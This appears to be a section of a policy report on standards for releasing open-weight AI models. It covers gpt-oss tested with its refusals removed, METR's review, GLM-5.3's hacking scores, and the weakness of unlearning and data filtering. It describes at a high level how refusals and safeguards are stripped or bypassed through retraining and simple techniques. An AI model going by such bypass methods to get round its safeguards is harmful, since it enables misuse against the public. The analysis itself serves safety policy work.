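The study shows that a developer can test a model with its safeguards removed before release, publish the method and pass. The standard was therefore not a ban at the level of capability open models had reached in mid-2025. But OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals with little difficulty, and the model passed because it was not capable enough to reach the High threshold even without them. The result does not show how a more capable model could pass.

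OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models is probably fair to the public, because it overstated how much of an advance gpt-oss was. OpenAI did not retrain the other models, which made them look weaker.

METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. The model card lists nine that OpenAI adopted. METR thought OpenAI had addressed five of the six most urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth, which was to publish clear criteria for High. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them, so outsiders cannot tell how close gpt-oss came to reaching them.

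METR did not evaluate whether OpenAI should release the weights. In the Centre's report, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel complain that the decision relied on "a moving target" and had no external oversight. METR's review shows that outsiders improved the test, which answers part of the complaint, but OpenAI alone set the threshold and judged the result.

In this test, OpenAI did not ask METR to consider an organisation with more resources than the assumed attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI also did not try adding back the biology documents it had filtered out of the training data, although it acknowledges that this might have raised the scores further.

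Cost is another concern. Few university groups or small companies could afford to imitate an attacker with a budget of millions, so requiring every open developer to do so might keep small ones from releasing their models. A standard could avoid this by requiring the full test only when a model with its refusals removed comes close to the risk threshold on cheaper tests.

### Open releases since gpt-oss

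No later open-weight release appears to have a published assessment as thorough as this one. Özcan and her co-authors note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations. Governments have tested some models, but often too late to affect their release. For example, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment on July 8.

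Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Z.ai also trained the model to reject malicious requests and restricted its most sensitive hacking features to vetted partners.

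GLM-5.3's weights went online on August 28. *GLM-5.3* (2026), published by the German technology site KIberblick, reproduces figures from the company's documentation, according to which the model's hacking abilities had developed faster than expected. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a browser-attack test on which its best rival, Kimi K3, had scored 32% in July. With a gap of more than 20 points, the marginal risk is hard to describe as small, at least on this test.

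Once the model was published, anyone able to run and retrain it could get around the restrictions on sensitive features. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic also got past the added refusals with simple techniques. Z.ai's delay shows that a company can stage an open release and still publish a very capable model at the end. It is not an example of a model passing a safeguards-removed standard, because Z.ai is not known to have published a score after hostile retraining or a threshold to compare it with.

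### Where the line sits and how soon open models reach it

Whether the standard feels like a ban depends first on where the threshold is set. The invented model could be released today under a threshold of 65, but a threshold of 40 would have ruled out even the model that anyone can already download, which scores 55. Yet the people who propose standards say much more about how to test models than about where to set the threshold. OpenAI keeps its thresholds private, the Centre for Future Generations leaves them to government institutes, and Tse and colleagues rely on a holistic judgement.

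Open developers can fairly complain about that vagueness, because they have to know where the line is before they spend a large sum on training. Otherwise, they may end up with a model they cannot publish. A closed company that misjudges the line can still add safeguards after launch.

The evidence on timing favours the critics. When OpenAI published gpt-oss, it was already treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High for biology. An open model with the same abilities would have failed OpenAI's test. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months. ChatGPT Agent launched in July 2025, so if that lag held for biology, an open model would have matched it between January and July 2026. These dates are rough because the estimates are for capabilities in general.

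Models have also improved quickly at hacking. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, no model got through a simulated network without hints. By October 2026, GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security company Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. The scores are not directly comparable because the exercises differ, but a model that fails every exercise poses less of a problem than one that completes some.

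Fasano and colleagues give another measure of how quickly open-weight models follow closed ones. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. About five months later, it found strong abilities of the same kind in GLM-5.3. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

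OpenAI's model passed the test, but the company warned in its 2025 study that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace. Safe releases would then need new approaches, it said.

### Whether lasting safeguards will exist

The standard limits open-weight models only as long as attackers can remove their safeguards. An open developer that invented a lasting safeguard could publish a model that scores 62 today, so the standard gives open developers a reason to research lasting safeguards, which is the research they most need.

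Research has so far done little to solve this problem. Besides filtering, the main hope is unlearning, which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Tse and colleagues report that existing methods tend to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and that researchers have undone leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. They also cite evidence that the gap between a model's dangerous abilities with and without safeguards grows with model size. Casper and colleagues say it isn't yet clear whether anyone can build in enough resistance to be a meaningful barrier.

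Filtering training data looks better, but its effect depends on how the developer does it. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of several biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's training. It found no clear difference in biology between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. Stricter filters have worked better elsewhere, though retraining can still restore much of what they remove.

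Some proposals would avoid the problem by holding back part of the model. In a split deployment, users run some layers of the model on their own computers and the developer runs the rest. Casper and colleagues also discuss tying a model to particular hardware and encrypting it so that it works only with the developer's help. They don't count any of the three as open-weight release in the usual sense, because users can't run the whole model independently. Encryption is also far from ready, since current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters.

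Even if safeguards do not improve, Tse and colleagues would let the line rise as society becomes more resilient, for example when DNA suppliers screen all orders or hospitals repair their software faster. This gives open developers a way forward without a breakthrough in training, though they would have to wait for other people to act.

### Models published in other countries

Both sides agree that one country's rule cannot control what people elsewhere publish. The AI Alliance warned NIST that strict guidance would hold back responsible developers while others, perhaps under different guidelines, released less safe models. *Red Lines*, a June 2026 report on Chinese AI, supports the factual part of the warning by counting at least seven Chinese developers that publish highly capable open-weight models.

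An American standard would prevent harm mainly when an American company was about to publish the world's most capable open model. In 2026, however, the open models that set new records for hacking came from two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Moonshot. A marginal-risk exception would let American companies release similarly capable models, but only after someone else had.

This is a strong argument against a national standard with no such exception. It is weaker against the EU's approach, because the AI Act also covers foreign providers that publish weights in the EU. Enforcement against a company with no European business would be difficult, but a large developer with customers in Europe has business there to lose.

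Developers in China also take these risks more seriously than the Alliance's warning implies. Z.ai helped write a framework that calls for hostile retraining, and DeepSeek now requires separate approval before it publishes weights. Both measures are voluntary, but they make it less likely that an American or European developer would be alone in holding back weights.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls risk management for open-weight models an "area of mutual interest", since the models cross borders and no single developer can control them. It says a worst-case assessment has to examine the harm a model could do after malicious fine-tuning. It adds that nobody yet knows how to estimate that worst case rigorously, so countries that agreed on the principle could still dispute the results.

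### How much the benefits should count

Jung criticized NIST's draft most sharply for weighing the benefits of openness only in a footnote on the last page. A danger line has the same defect because it depends only on harm, so a model that scores above the line fails however useful it would be.

The benefits of open weights matter when a government sets the risk threshold or decides whether to allow exceptions above it. They do not affect the test, because a model that scores 62 without its safeguards gets that score however useful it is, and its usefulness does not make its refusals harder to remove. A critic could therefore accept testing without safeguards, and the assumption that safeguards can be removed, and still argue for a higher threshold.

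It is hard to say how much higher, because the available figures don't measure what people would lose if they could download every model below the line and none above it. The AI Alliance cites an estimate that AI could add $10 trillion to the world economy, but the estimate includes closed models. The Centre for Future Generations cites a study projecting that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but admits that research on advanced open-weight models in particular is limited.

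Many users would lose little, because adapting a model to medical notes or a minority language rarely requires one that could plan a cyberattack. Safety researchers would lose more, since some of their work requires direct access to the weights and the newest models may behave in ways that older ones do not.

Cyber defence is the hardest case, because defenders want the most capable model for the same reasons that attackers do. Defenders can get some of the benefit without the weights being published. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, with the weights still private, it also published a record of 2,436 vulnerabilities it had identified in 269 open-source projects. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

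Defenders who depend on a company for access can lose it, as when export controls took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026. Anyone who had built their defences around those models had to wait, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working. Giving vetted defenders early access through a service does not solve this problem, and letting them download the weights means trusting all of them not to leak a copy.
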